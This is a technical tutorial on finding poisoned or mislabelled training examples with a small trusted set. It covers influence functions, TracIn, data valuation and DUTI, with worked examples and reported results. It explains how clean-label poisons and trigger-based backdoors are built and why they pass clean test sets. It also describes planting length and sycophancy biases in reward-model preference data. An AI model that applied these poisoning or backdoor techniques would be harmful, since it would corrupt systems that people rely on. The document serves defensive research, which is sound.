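# Using a small trusted set to find poisoned or mislabelled training data, and collecting that set from crowd workers

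## What a trusted set is and what it is meant to catch

A trusted set is a small collection of examples that people have checked carefully. It serves as a reference for finding bad examples in a much larger collection that nobody has checked. The idea belongs to supervised learning, in which a computer program learns a task from examples with answers attached. Each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the recorded answer: "frog", say, or "truck". A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of such classes. Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions sit close to the labels, and the loss measures how far apart the two are. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the aim of training as

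$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} L\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

where $F_\Theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\Theta$, $x_i$ is one of the $S$ training inputs, $z_i$ is its label and $L$ is the loss. The formula takes the labels to be true. In practice $z_i$ is whatever somebody wrote down, and a classifier lowers its loss by matching a wrong label just as it does by matching a right one.

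Large training sets come from web scraping, automatic labelling and crowd workers, who are paid per task through an online platform. These sets contain tens of thousands or millions of examples. Checking every example costs too much, but checking a few is usually possible.

### How training data go wrong

Many experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a public collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, including frogs, trucks, cats, dogs and ships. The simplest corruption to picture is a random slip, such as a tired worker pressing the wrong key and labelling a frog as a truck. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues imitated such slips by replacing a chosen share of the labels with labels drawn evenly from all the classes. These errors are spread across the classes, so thousands of frogs still have the right label and no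 other class gains many mislabelled frogs.

Errors can also be concentrated in one class. Workers who struggle to tell cats from dogs in tiny photographs may label a third of the cats as dogs while getting every truck right. Researchers describe this with a corruption matrix, whose entry $C_{ij}$ gives the probability that an example of true class $i$ carries the label $j$. Random mistakes put small probabilities across a whole row of the matrix, whereas confusing cats with dogs puts one large probability in a single cell. Concentrated errors do more damage, because once most of the cats are labelled "dog", a classifier that fits the data well will call cats dogs. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without any correction, the test error, averaged over all levels of corruption, was roughly 32 percent when errors were evenly spread and roughly 53 percent when all the wrong labels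 in each class named the same other class.

An error that follows a rule is harder to notice. Suppose whoever labelled the photographs marked every seaplane floating on water as a ship. A search for examples that differ from their neighbours will miss these errors, because the pictures most similar to a mislabelled seaplane are other seaplanes, also labelled "ship". *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (Zhang, Zhu and Wright, 2018) distinguishes errors that stand out from their surroundings, which are fairly easy to find, from systematic errors like this one, which are much harder to find because the data look self-consistent. Comparing the training data with themselves cannot reveal that seaplanes are aircraft, so that knowledge has to come from outside the data.

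The examples so far were all mislabelled by accident. A poisoned example is one that somebody altered or inserted on purpose to change what the trained model does. The crudest way to poison data is label flipping, where the attacker only attaches wrong labels; *GShield* (2025) gives the example of a fish labelled as a dog. On its own, that example is indistinguishable from an accidental error. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an attacker may need to flip a large share of the labels to ruin a model's overall performance, but that a few wrongly labelled examples are enough to change its answer on one chosen input.

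A clean-label attack leaves the label correct and changes the picture. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced the term and showed how such an attack works on a classifier that tells dogs from fish. The attacker picks a target $t$, a particular photograph of a fish that the classifier should get wrong, and a base $b$, an ordinary photograph of a dog. The poison $p$ is then the picture that solves

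$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

where $f$ gives the network's internal representation of a picture, its features. The second term keeps the poison looking like the dog, and $\beta$ sets how strictly. The first term pushes its features on top of the fish's. A human reviewer sees a dog, labels it "dog", and is right. Training then stretches the "dog" region to take in the poison, and the fish, which lies almost at the same spot, goes with it. Shafahi and colleagues repeated the attack 1,099 times with a different target each time, adding one poison to about 1,800 training pictures, and it worked every time. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average.

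The attack got that perfect score partly because the researchers retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network. That layer had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures, so it was bound to fit the poison. When they trained all the layers of another network, they needed about 50 poisons per target and succeeded up to 60 percent of the time.

In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, a pattern that the attacker has chosen. In the standard example, Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of US road signs to label stop signs as speed limit signs whenever they had a yellow Post-it note on them. They did this by adding altered pictures with false labels to the training data. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point.

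These names overlap because "backdoor" describes what the trained model does, while "clean-label" and "label flipping" describe what the attacker did to the data. Attackers have built backdoors from correctly labelled pictures. They can also build one by changing only labels, as Dey and Islam (2026) confirmed in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* by rerunning an attack called FLIP. FLIP changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels and no pictures, so the trigger never appears in the training data. When the trigger was added to test pictures from the attacked class, the trained model still assigned 99.7 percent of them to the class the attacker wanted. In the version that makes the model classify trucks as deer, 1,297 of the 1,500 changed labels belonged to trucks, which would look like careless work on trucks to someone auditing the labels. A defender therefore cannot separate accidental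 errors from hostile ones before choosing a tool for each.

### How a trusted set differs from a validation set and a test set

Developers use a trusted set to identify training examples that may be poisoned or mislabelled. This differs from the validation and test sets they already hold back, which evaluate the model as a whole. They use the validation set to choose the model's settings, and the test set to measure the finished model on examples that weren't used to build it.

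A trusted set also differs from validation and test sets in its contents. Developers usually split validation and test sets off from the same collection as the training data, so these sets have the same faults. If the labellers called every seaplane a ship, the validation set also contains seaplanes labelled as ships, and a classifier that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. Trusted examples must therefore be verified individually. They don't have to be representative of the rest of the data, whereas a test set with the wrong proportions gives a misleading score. Zhang and colleagues do not assume that the trusted items are a random sample, so an expert can pick cases where the labels seem doubtful.

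A perfectly clean test set would often be enough to catch a crude attack. NIST observes that poisoning meant to degrade a whole model usually shows up in standard performance figures, though a bad figure does not reveal which examples caused it. But good results on a clean test set do not rule out subtler attacks. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a targeted attack affects a single input, and that a backdoor does not activate on clean test data because they do not contain the trigger. A buyer who accepts any model above some accuracy on held-out data will therefore accept the road-sign classifier with the Post-it backdoor.

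The same verified examples can sometimes serve more than one of these purposes, and papers use the names loosely, often calling a trusted set a "clean validation set". Whatever they are called, examples used to guide the cleaning of the training data cannot also give a fair measure of how well the cleaning worked.

### Why a set too small to learn from is still useful

Showing that a classifier is wrong somewhere takes far less information than building a good one. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented data set about students at Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books. Each student has two numbers, one for magical ancestry and one for education, and a label recording whether the Ministry of Magic hired them. The records are biased against well-educated students from non-magical families, while a fair rule would consider only education. The trusted set consists of two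 students, each labelled with the correct decision. Training on those two alone gives a poor rule, since many different lines separate two points. But the classifier trained on the full records disagrees with the trusted labels, and a search for the few labels that would have to change to remove the disagreement finds the biased records.

The effect also appears on real images. Hendrycks and colleagues used trusted examples to estimate how the labels in CIFAR-10 had been corrupted and to correct for it during training. Averaged over kinds and levels of corruption, the test error was about 29 percent with the trusted examples alone, 43 percent with all the data and no correction, and 7 percent with all the data and the correction. Trusted and untrusted data can therefore be much more useful together than either is alone. However, those trusted sets held thousands of images, and the goal was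 a better classifier rather than a list of suspect examples, so the results do not show that a handful of trusted examples will find every error.

Both of these papers date from 2018 and depart from most earlier work on corrupted labels, which treated every training example as suspect. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that people already gather trusted data for validation and testing, and could set some aside to help with training. They credit a few slightly earlier papers with using clean labels in a similar way. NIST describes an older, related method called RONI ("Reject On Negative Impact"), which adds an example to the training data and discards it if the model's accuracy drops. This works only when poison lowers accuracy, and Shafahi and colleagues noted that their clean-label poisons barely do.

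### Measuring a detector

A detector flags the training examples it rates as suspicious. The measures below describe how good its flags are. The last column gives their values for a backdoor test in *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), whose detector compares CIFAR-10 pictures with a small set of clean ones. The attack poisoned 500 pictures, or 1 percent of the training set.

| Measure | Definition | In this test |
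|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (recall) | corrupted examples flagged ÷ all corrupted examples | 98.2% (491 of 500) |
| False positive rate | sound examples flagged ÷ all sound examples | 1.02% (about 505 of 49,500) |
| Precision | corrupted examples flagged ÷ all flagged examples | about 49% (491 of 996) |

Half of the flagged pictures are sound, even though the first two figures look excellent. Sound pictures outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among them produces many false alarms. If the attacker had poisoned only 50 pictures and the two rates had stayed the same, precision would have dropped to about 9 percent. Precision is the most important figure for anyone who plans to review the flagged pictures by hand.

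None of these numbers shows whether the attack still works. To find out, researchers delete the flagged examples, retrain the model and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs targeted by the attacker that get the attacker's intended answer. In a backdoor attack, those inputs are test pictures containing the trigger. After Yang and colleagues removed the pictures their detector had flagged in CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged 0.5 percent. Removing the same number of pictures from each class at random left it at 94 percent.

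An attack success rate needs to be compared with the error rate of a model trained without poisoned labels. Dey and Islam trained a model on entirely correct labels, and it still classified 6.1 percent of dogs with the trigger as cats, because small pictures of dogs and cats look alike. For trucks and deer, the figure was 0.1 percent. An attack success rate of 6 percent therefore means that the backdoor isn't working for dogs and cats, but that it is for trucks and deer.

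Better detection doesn't always make a model safer. Dey and Islam compared their check with Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors. Confident Learning was better at ranking corrupted examples above sound ones on two of the four class pairs tested, but on the dog-to-cat attack it left 2.6 times as much attack success as their check did. A defender also has to track ordinary accuracy and the amount of data removed, since deleting nearly all the data would defeat any attack.

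### The order of the job

The work starts with choosing a detection method, then deciding how large and how clean the trusted set has to be. The next step is to collect labels from crowd workers and combine their answers, with safeguards against careless or hostile workers. The last step is to act on the flagged examples.

It is better to choose a detector before collecting the trusted examples, because detectors need different things. The method of Zhang and colleagues needs correct labels, and can also use the expert's confidence in each label. The detector of Yang and colleagues needs untampered examples from every class, because it compares each picture only with clean pictures carrying the same label. Han and colleagues need verified poisons as well as verified clean examples, so their inspectors must keep the bad pictures they find.

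What the trusted set is meant to catch also determines what to ask the workers. "What is in this picture?" is the right question for finding mislabelled examples. But a worker shown a clean-label poisoned picture of a dog will correctly answer "a dog", and the poison will go into the trusted set.

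## Scoring each training example by its effect on the trusted set

The most direct way to judge a training example is to delete it, retrain the classifier from scratch and measure the change in loss on the trusted set. If the loss falls, the example was making the classifier worse, and its label is worth checking. This procedure, called leave-one-out retraining, needs one training run per example, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10. Most of the methods below estimate its result, or something close to it, with much less computation.

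Suppose four crowd workers measure the same object and record 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 5.0. The model is a single number $\theta$, chosen to minimise the average squared error, so it equals the mean, 2.0. The trusted set is a single careful measurement by an expert, also 1.0, and the squared loss on it is $(2.0 - 1.0)^2 = 1$. Removing the 5.0 lowers the mean to 1.0 and the trusted loss to 0, a change of −1. Removing the 1.2 instead raises the mean to 2.27 and the trusted loss by 0.60, and removing either the worker's 1.0 or the 0.8 also raises the loss.

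### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out the derivation. It begins by giving a training example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ instead of deleting it:

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta)$$

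The gradient of a loss, written $\nabla L$, lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. At a minimum it is zero. The extra weight disturbs that balance by $\epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, and the parameters have to shift by some amount $\Delta$ to restore it. How far they shift depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves. To a first approximation,

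$$0 \approx H\Delta + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Deleting an example is the same as giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$, because each example starts with a weight of $1/n$. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient of the loss on a trusted example $z'$ gives the estimated change in that loss when $z$ is gone:

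$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

In the toy case, the trusted gradient is $2(2.0 - 1.0) = 2$, the Hessian is 2, and the gradient for the label 5.0 is $2(2.0 - 5.0) = -6$. The estimate is therefore $\frac14 \times 2 \times \frac12 \times (-6) = -1.5$. The same sum for each label gives:

| Label removed | New mean | True change in trusted loss | Estimated change |
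|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.5 |
| 1.2 | 2.27 | +0.60 | +0.4 |
| 1.0 | 2.33 | +0.78 | +0.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.40 | +0.96 | +0.6 |

The estimate for 5.0 is impossible because a squared loss of 1 cannot fall by 1.5. The formula approximates the curved loss with a straight line. But it still puts the four labels in the right order, which is all a detector needs to rank examples for review.

The four estimates add up to zero. This always happens at an exact minimum, because the gradients of the training examples cancel there. So even a perfectly labelled training set will normally contain examples that seem to do harm. A score of the wrong sign is therefore weak evidence of an error, and a reviewer should look for scores far from the rest. The sign often causes confusion because most papers report the effect of adding weight to an example, which reverses the signs in the table. In those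 papers, a positive score marks a harmful example.

This derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, with the loss curving upward in every direction, which seldom happens with neural networks. It also needs the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. For ResNet-18, a fairly small image network with 11 million parameters, the Hessian has about 120 trillion entries. Programs therefore add a small constant to its diagonal to make it invertible, and approximate the product of its inverse and a gradient without storing the matrix. Because the trusted set is small, a program can multiply the inverse Hessian by the total trusted gradient once, and then needs only one further product for each training example.

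The scores are informative but rough. Zhu and Cangelosi used them to predict a network's outputs after training on random halves of the data, then checked the predictions by training on 100 such halves. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs (1 would be perfect agreement) was 0.50 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.43 for a collection of food photographs. Influence is a first-order approximation to DUTI, the search for label changes used in the Hogwarts example.

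### Following the effect through training

TracIn, a method from 2020, avoids the Hessian by looking at how training unfolded. A network learns in steps. At each step $t$, the training program takes a batch of examples $B_t$ and moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss on the batch. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the distance. TracIn estimates how much each step on $z$ lowered the loss on a trusted example $z'$, and adds up the results. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, write it as

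$$I(z \to z') = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\; \nabla L(z',\theta_t)\cdot \nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

The product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so learning from $z$ also improves the answer on $z'$. Here a positive score means the example is helpful, which is the opposite of the usual convention for influence functions. In the toy case, with $\theta$ at 2.0 and a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the label 5.0 contributes $0.1 \times 2 \times (-6) = -1.2$, so the step raises the trusted loss by roughly 1.2.

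TracIn scores an example by what the network learned from it during training, even if the network would have learned the same thing from a hundred similar examples. Its score can therefore differ from the effect of leaving that example out and retraining. This difference matters less for finding errors, because a wrong label pushes the network in the wrong direction even if other examples later correct it. The practical drawback is storage, since the method needs copies of the network saved at several points during training.

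Gradients are as large as the model, so researchers working with language models have looked for ways to shrink them. In *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri (2025) keep only a random selection of each gradient's entries. They flipped 20 percent of the labels in several text data sets and compared methods on four of them. Random selection found the flipped labels about as well as two more computationally demanding compression methods. LiSSA, an older iterative approximation of the inverse Hessian, did worst on all four.

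In *For-Value*, Deng, Zeng and colleagues (2025) score training examples without computing gradients through the network. Their score compares the model's internal representation of a training text with that of a trusted text, and weights the comparison by how similar the model's prediction errors are on the two. This takes one run of the model over each text. In one test, they flipped half of the labels on photographs of cats and dogs, and they report that their score found the mislabelled examples as well as or better than gradient-based methods. With two classes and half of the labels flipped, the training labels carry no information, so a detector has to rely on the trusted examples and on what the model learned beforehand.

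### Averaging over many training sets

Leave-one-out scores can miss the effect of duplicated examples. If a training set contains two copies of the same mislabelled picture, deleting one changes very little because the other remains. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a small data set in which three examples had nonzero leave-one-out values. Duplicating every example made all the values zero.

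Data valuation deals with this by asking what an example adds to many different training sets, including those that lack its duplicates. It borrows from game theory, where the players in a cooperative game share out what they have jointly earned. Here the players are the $n$ training examples in a data set $D$, and $v(S)$ is the performance on the trusted set of a model trained only on the subset $S$. The Banzhaf value of an example $z$ is the average improvement from adding it, over every subset of the other examples:

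$$\beta(z) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z\}} \big[\, v(S \cup \{z\}) - v(S) \,\big]$$

The better-known Shapley value averages an example's effect within each subset size, then averages across sizes. Very small and very large subsets are rarer than mid-sized ones, so this method gives them more weight than the Banzhaf value does. Under either rule, an example with a low or negative value is suspect.

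Applying the formula directly requires more training runs than leave-one-out, with $2^{n-1}$ pairs of models for each example. Nearest-neighbour classifiers avoid these runs because they have no parameters to train. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by a vote among the $k$ training examples closest to it, usually after a pretrained network has converted pictures into features. Because only the $k$ closest members of a subset vote, a program can sort the training examples by distance from a trusted example and then count the subsets in which a given example would change the result, without listing them. The brute-force calculation could not handle even 30 training examples in ten hours, whereas the fastest exact algorithm in the 2026 paper handled a million, for one trusted example, within the same limit. However, the values describe the nearest-neighbour classifier, which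 may not be the model that the developer wants to clean the data for.

The same paper tests how well these values find errors by flipping 5 percent of the training labels in 12 data sets and flagging the examples with the lowest values under each method. It reports F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when a method flags all the errors and nothing else. But the reported recall is double the precision, so the methods flagged about two examples for every flipped label and could reach an F1 of at most 0.67.

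| Method | F1 across the 12 data sets |
|---|---|
| Shapley value, nearest neighbours, partial credit | 0.03 to 0.52 |
| Influence function | 0.00 to 0.48 |
| Banzhaf value, nearest neighbours, all-or-nothing | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| Random | 0.00 to 0.09 |

"Partial credit" means that $v$ is the share of neighbours voting for the right label, and "all-or-nothing" means that $v$ is 1 if the vote gives the right label and 0 otherwise. The spread within each row matters at least as much as the ranking. For example, the partial-credit Shapley value found 77 percent of the flipped labels in a fraud data set, with a precision of 39 percent, but did no better than chance on another data set, called click.

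A method can find more label errors yet improve the classifier less. When the researchers changed the labels of the lowest-valued examples, the first changes suggested by the partial-credit method often did not change the classifier's accuracy. Many of those labels were wrong, but correctly labelled neighbours were already outvoting them. The all-or-nothing values picked out fewer flipped labels, but changing the ones they picked raised accuracy more. Someone who pays experts to review each suspect label may therefore prefer the all-or-nothing values.

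### When scores without a trusted set do better

All of these methods use the trusted set to decide whether an example does harm. Self-influence does not need one. It is the estimated effect of an example on its own loss,

$$\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

or TracIn's equivalent, with $z$ in both places. A network can classify an ordinary frog correctly without having trained on that particular picture, because thousands of other frogs have taught it what it needs. It can match a frog labelled "truck" only by learning that picture specifically, so removing the picture would change the loss on it a great deal. In the toy case, the self-influence of 5.0 is 18, and no other label exceeds 2.9. On the original MNIST training set, with no labels altered, Zhu and Cangelosi inspected the 20 images with the highest self-influence and found that 16 were wrongly labelled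 or ambiguous.

Myrtakis and colleagues tested whether a trusted set improves on this. They used samples of three image collections and three collections of tabular data, corrupted about 10 percent of the training examples in each, and calculated four scores from the same TracIn estimates:

- self-influence;
- the sum of an example's effects on all the clean validation examples;
- the average size of those effects, ignoring whether they were good or bad;
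- a sum calculated separately for each class.

Self-influence was best at finding randomly flipped labels. The plain sum over the validation set was worst, although this score follows most directly from leave-one-out.

The sum fails because good and bad effects cancel. A frog labelled "truck" makes the network worse at recognising the trusted frogs, but it may also make the network more likely to predict "truck", which lowers the loss on the trusted trucks. The sum of the two effects can be close to zero. Combining all the trusted gradients before comparing them with the training examples saves computation, but it produces exactly this sum and so has the same problem. Splitting the sum by class or ignoring the signs avoids some of the cancellation, but neither score did better than self-influence in these tests.

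Self-influence did less well when only a small share of the labels was wrong, and much less well when the errors were all in one class, especially in networks trained from scratch. The one-class data also contained fewer errors, which probably explains part of the drop. A more basic problem is that self-influence finds labels that disagree with the rest of the data, so it would miss the seaplanes labelled "ship". In the toy case, suppose that the object really measures 5.0 and the other three workers all made the same mistake. The self-influence scores do not change, so 5.0, the only correct label, still ranks as the most suspicious. With 5.0 as the trusted value, however, removing the label 5.0 raises the trusted loss from 9 to 16, while removing any of the others lowers it.

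Later work has improved the scores that use trusted data without reversing the result for random errors. In *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced Diff-In, which estimates how the difference between training with and without an example changes from one step to the next, accounting for the curvature of the loss. They corrupted a fifth of the labels at random in three image collections and in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where they replaced right answers with other numbers. The table gives the percentage of errors among the fifth of the examples that each score ranked most suspicious. Random selection would give 20 percent.

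| Data set | Diff-In, self-influence | Diff-In, effect on validation set | TracIn, self-influence | Original influence function, self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 91.4 | 84.3 | 79.5 | 42.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 88.2 | 87.9 | 76.3 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet | 53.6 | 47.2 | 46.4 | 19.1 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 85.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |

With the better estimator, the validation-set score did better than TracIn's self-influence on all four data sets, but self-influence computed with that same estimator did better still. The choice of estimator often makes more difference than whether a validation set is used. The original influence function, with its inverse Hessian, did about as well as chance on the two larger image collections. A developer who tries influence once, with a poor estimator, could easily conclude that the idea does not work.

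A trusted set ought to help when labelling errors are confined to one class. *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) tested this case by keeping only the fours and nines from MNIST and relabelling 20 percent of the nines as fours. It then scored each training image by its average effect on the correctly labelled test images that the network had misclassified. Using only the misclassified images also leaves out many examples whose effects might cancel the signal. With a suitable threshold, the scores flagged almost 90 percent of the flipped labels and 0.40 percent of the sound ones. Given the numbers of images, that is a precision of about 96 percent, although the researchers knew which labels were flipped when they examined the thresholds.

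The same approach separated good labels from bad ones much less clearly on chest X-rays, where the researchers relabelled a fifth of the positive diagnoses of fluid around the lungs as negative. For one misclassified X-ray, 3 of the 10 training images with the most harmful scores had flipped labels. The network was deeper and the Hessian covered only its last layer, which may partly explain the weaker result. The digit results show that a score based on trusted examples can find one-class errors, but Jørgensen and her co-authors did not run self-influence on the same data, so it is unclear how much the trusted examples helped.

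For scattered random mistakes, the evidence favours scoring the training set by self-influence and using the trusted examples only to check the results. The case for scoring against trusted examples applies to errors that share a pattern, but not to backdoors, because a poisoned example may have almost no effect on the loss of trusted examples that lack the trigger.

### Preference data for language models

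Shared patterns of error are a particular worry in the data that developers use to adjust language models to human preferences. A person sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. From many such pairs, developers train a reward model, which gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical score $r_\theta(x,y)$, and they then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The loss for one pair is

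$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r_\theta(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. A mislabelled example here is a pair with the wrong answer marked as better. People who are tired or unsure may favour whichever answer is longer, or whichever flatters the user, and the reward model will learn to do the same.

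Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, planted these two biases in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human preferences between an AI assistant's answers. In one training set of 15,000 pairs, they flipped 6.56 percent of the labels to favour longer answers. In another of the same size, they flipped 4.17 percent to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They trained reward models on the flawed data and calculated how much each pair influenced the loss on a trusted set built for each bias. The set for length had 2,629 pairs whose preferred answer was both helpful and short, and the set for sycophancy had 171 pairs whose preferred answer was helpful and objective.

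The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while other scoring methods, including two based on the reward model's own uncertainty and two based on distance from the trusted examples, scored about 0.6. The researchers also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which answer in each pair was more helpful. At the same false positive rate, influence found more of the flipped labels than either model did. Both models date from 2024 and developers have since released far stronger ones, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well a language model could check labels today.

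About 50 trusted pairs were enough to detect the biases accurately, but the AUC fell to 0.620 when the researchers took the trusted pairs from HelpSteer2, a different preference collection. Fifty pairs that matched the training data and the suspected fault were therefore more useful than a larger number of good pairs from elsewhere.

The most convincing result came from the original data, with no planted errors. Min and colleagues had people re-examine the 100 pairs that looked most harmful to performance on the trusted set of short, helpful answers, along with 100 pairs chosen at random. They found the wrong label on 47 of the suspicious pairs and 13 of the random ones. Of the other suspicious pairs, 38 had the right label and 15 were ties. A reviewer working from the ranked list would thus find errors three to four times as fast as one picking pairs at random, though more than half of the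 checks would find no error. Min and colleagues also found that flipping the labels of harmful pairs and retraining made the reward model more accurate. However, they measured this on the same trusted pairs that had guided the flips, which favours the method.

The researchers kept the computation manageable by training only a small set of added weights, a common way to adapt a large model, and compressing each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92.3 seconds. Because the slow step mostly processes the training data, a developer can try several trusted sets, each aimed at a different bias, with little more computation than one set requires.

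These scores may also help correct the labellers. In a simulation, an "expert" labelled 432 pairs and a "non-expert" labelled 8,218, and the two gave different weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The non-expert's weights were then adjusted according to which of its labels helped or harmed performance on the expert's pairs. This raised the agreement between them by 15.8 percent. Real workers would not adjust their weights so precisely, and they may also disagree about how correct an answer is.

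A second study from the same year had much less success. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, worked with about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from a public collection called TL;DR. They averaged the influence of each pair over 100 validation pairs, deleted the worst-scoring pairs and retrained the reward model. Deleting 10 percent of the pairs worked best, improving accuracy by 1.5 percent. The improvement was not statistically significant, and with 1,000 test pairs, chance alone produces differences of about that size.

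The two studies measured different things, since a detector can find many errors whose removal makes little difference to the model. Their reference sets also differed. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias drew their 100 pairs at random from the ordinary validation data without checking them, so the reference set probably contained the same kinds of error as the training set. It also didn't target any one fault, so opposite effects were more likely to cancel in the average. To save computing, they had removed the posts being summarized, so the reward model could not tell whether a summary was accurate.

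They also tried leaving out the Hessian and scoring pairs by the similarity of their gradients, which is close to what TracIn does at a single point in training. This found harmful pairs about as well as deleting pairs at random. But on every data set that Tan and colleagues tested, TracIn beat the methods that use an inverse Hessian. No estimator has come out ahead on all kinds of data, so before relying on one, it makes sense to flip a few hundred labels on purpose and count how many each score recovers. The flips should imitate the mistakes that the developer expects, because random flips will make self-influence look better than it would be against a shared bias.

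## Searching for label changes or weights that fit the trusted set

Leave-one-out scores can miss errors that support each other, such as thousands of seaplanes labelled "ship". Other methods search for new labels or weights for the whole training set at once, so that the trained model fits the trusted examples.

### The smallest set of label changes

DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items) is the method from the Hogwarts example. Zhang and colleagues start from an ideal version of the problem, which is to find new training labels that differ as little as possible from the recorded ones. The model trained on the new labels must get every trusted item right and must also reproduce the new labels themselves. Any example whose label had to change is a suspect.

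This is a two-level optimisation. The outer level chooses labels, and the inner level trains a model on them. Trying every choice is hopeless, since even 340 examples with two classes have $2^{340}$ possible labellings, each requiring a training run. DUTI therefore lets labels change gradually and turns the strict conditions into costs. When the labels are numbers, it moves each recorded label $y_i$ to $y_i + \delta_i$ and minimises

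$$T(\theta) + A(\theta, \delta) + \gamma \cdot \frac{|\delta_1| + \dots + |\delta_n|}{n}$$

where $\theta$ is the model that results from training on the altered labels. $T$ is its average loss on the trusted items, after multiplying each item's loss by the expert's confidence in that item. $A$ is its average loss on the $n$ altered training labels. The last term charges a price $\gamma$ for every unit of change, which tends to leave most labels exactly as they were. When the labels are classes, DUTI splits each one into shares, such as 0.8 "hired" and 0.2 "not hired", and charges for whatever share it takes away from the recorded class. It flags an example once another class holds the largest share.

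To reduce this total, the program must calculate how the trained model responds to a small change in a label. Zhang and colleagues use the inverse Hessian, as influence functions do, and likewise assume that the training loss has a single minimum. The program then adjusts the labels, retrains the model and repeats the process.

DUTI ranks suspect labels by varying $\gamma$, the penalty on changing labels. It starts at the highest $\gamma$ at which any label would change, then repeatedly halves $\gamma$ and solves the problem again from the previous solution until it has flagged more examples than the expert has agreed to check. Labels that change at a higher $\gamma$ rank higher, and the size of the change breaks ties. The changed label also serves as a suggested correction.

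In the toy case, the four measurements are 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 5.0, the model is their mean, the trusted value is 1.0, and the expert's confidence is 1. When the penalty on label changes is 8, DUTI changes no labels. It lowers the 5.0 to 3.0 at a penalty of 4, to 2.0 at 2, and to 1.5 at 1. The labels 1.2 and 0.8 start to change only when the penalty reaches 0.25. If the trusted value is 5.0 instead, DUTI changes the other three labels the first time the penalty is halved and leaves the 5.0 alone. DUTI needs the loss on the altered training labels to determine which label to change, because lowering any of the four by the same amount has the same effect on the mean.

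That part of the objective also helps DUTI find errors farther from the trusted examples. Zhang and colleagues generated 100 points along a sine wave and flipped one of its peaks upside down, which corrupted 24 of the points. They placed three trusted points near one side of the peak. DUTI flagged errors across the whole peak, while influence functions flagged only points near the trusted ones and missed half of the errors.

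### How well DUTI finds errors

Zhang and colleagues also tested DUTI on three real data sets:

| Data set | Trusted examples | Training examples | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Loan (credit decisions) | 40 | 340 | 96 |
| Adult Income (who earns over $50,000) | 40 | 1,000 | 218 |
| Handwritten digits | 160 | 400 | 133 |

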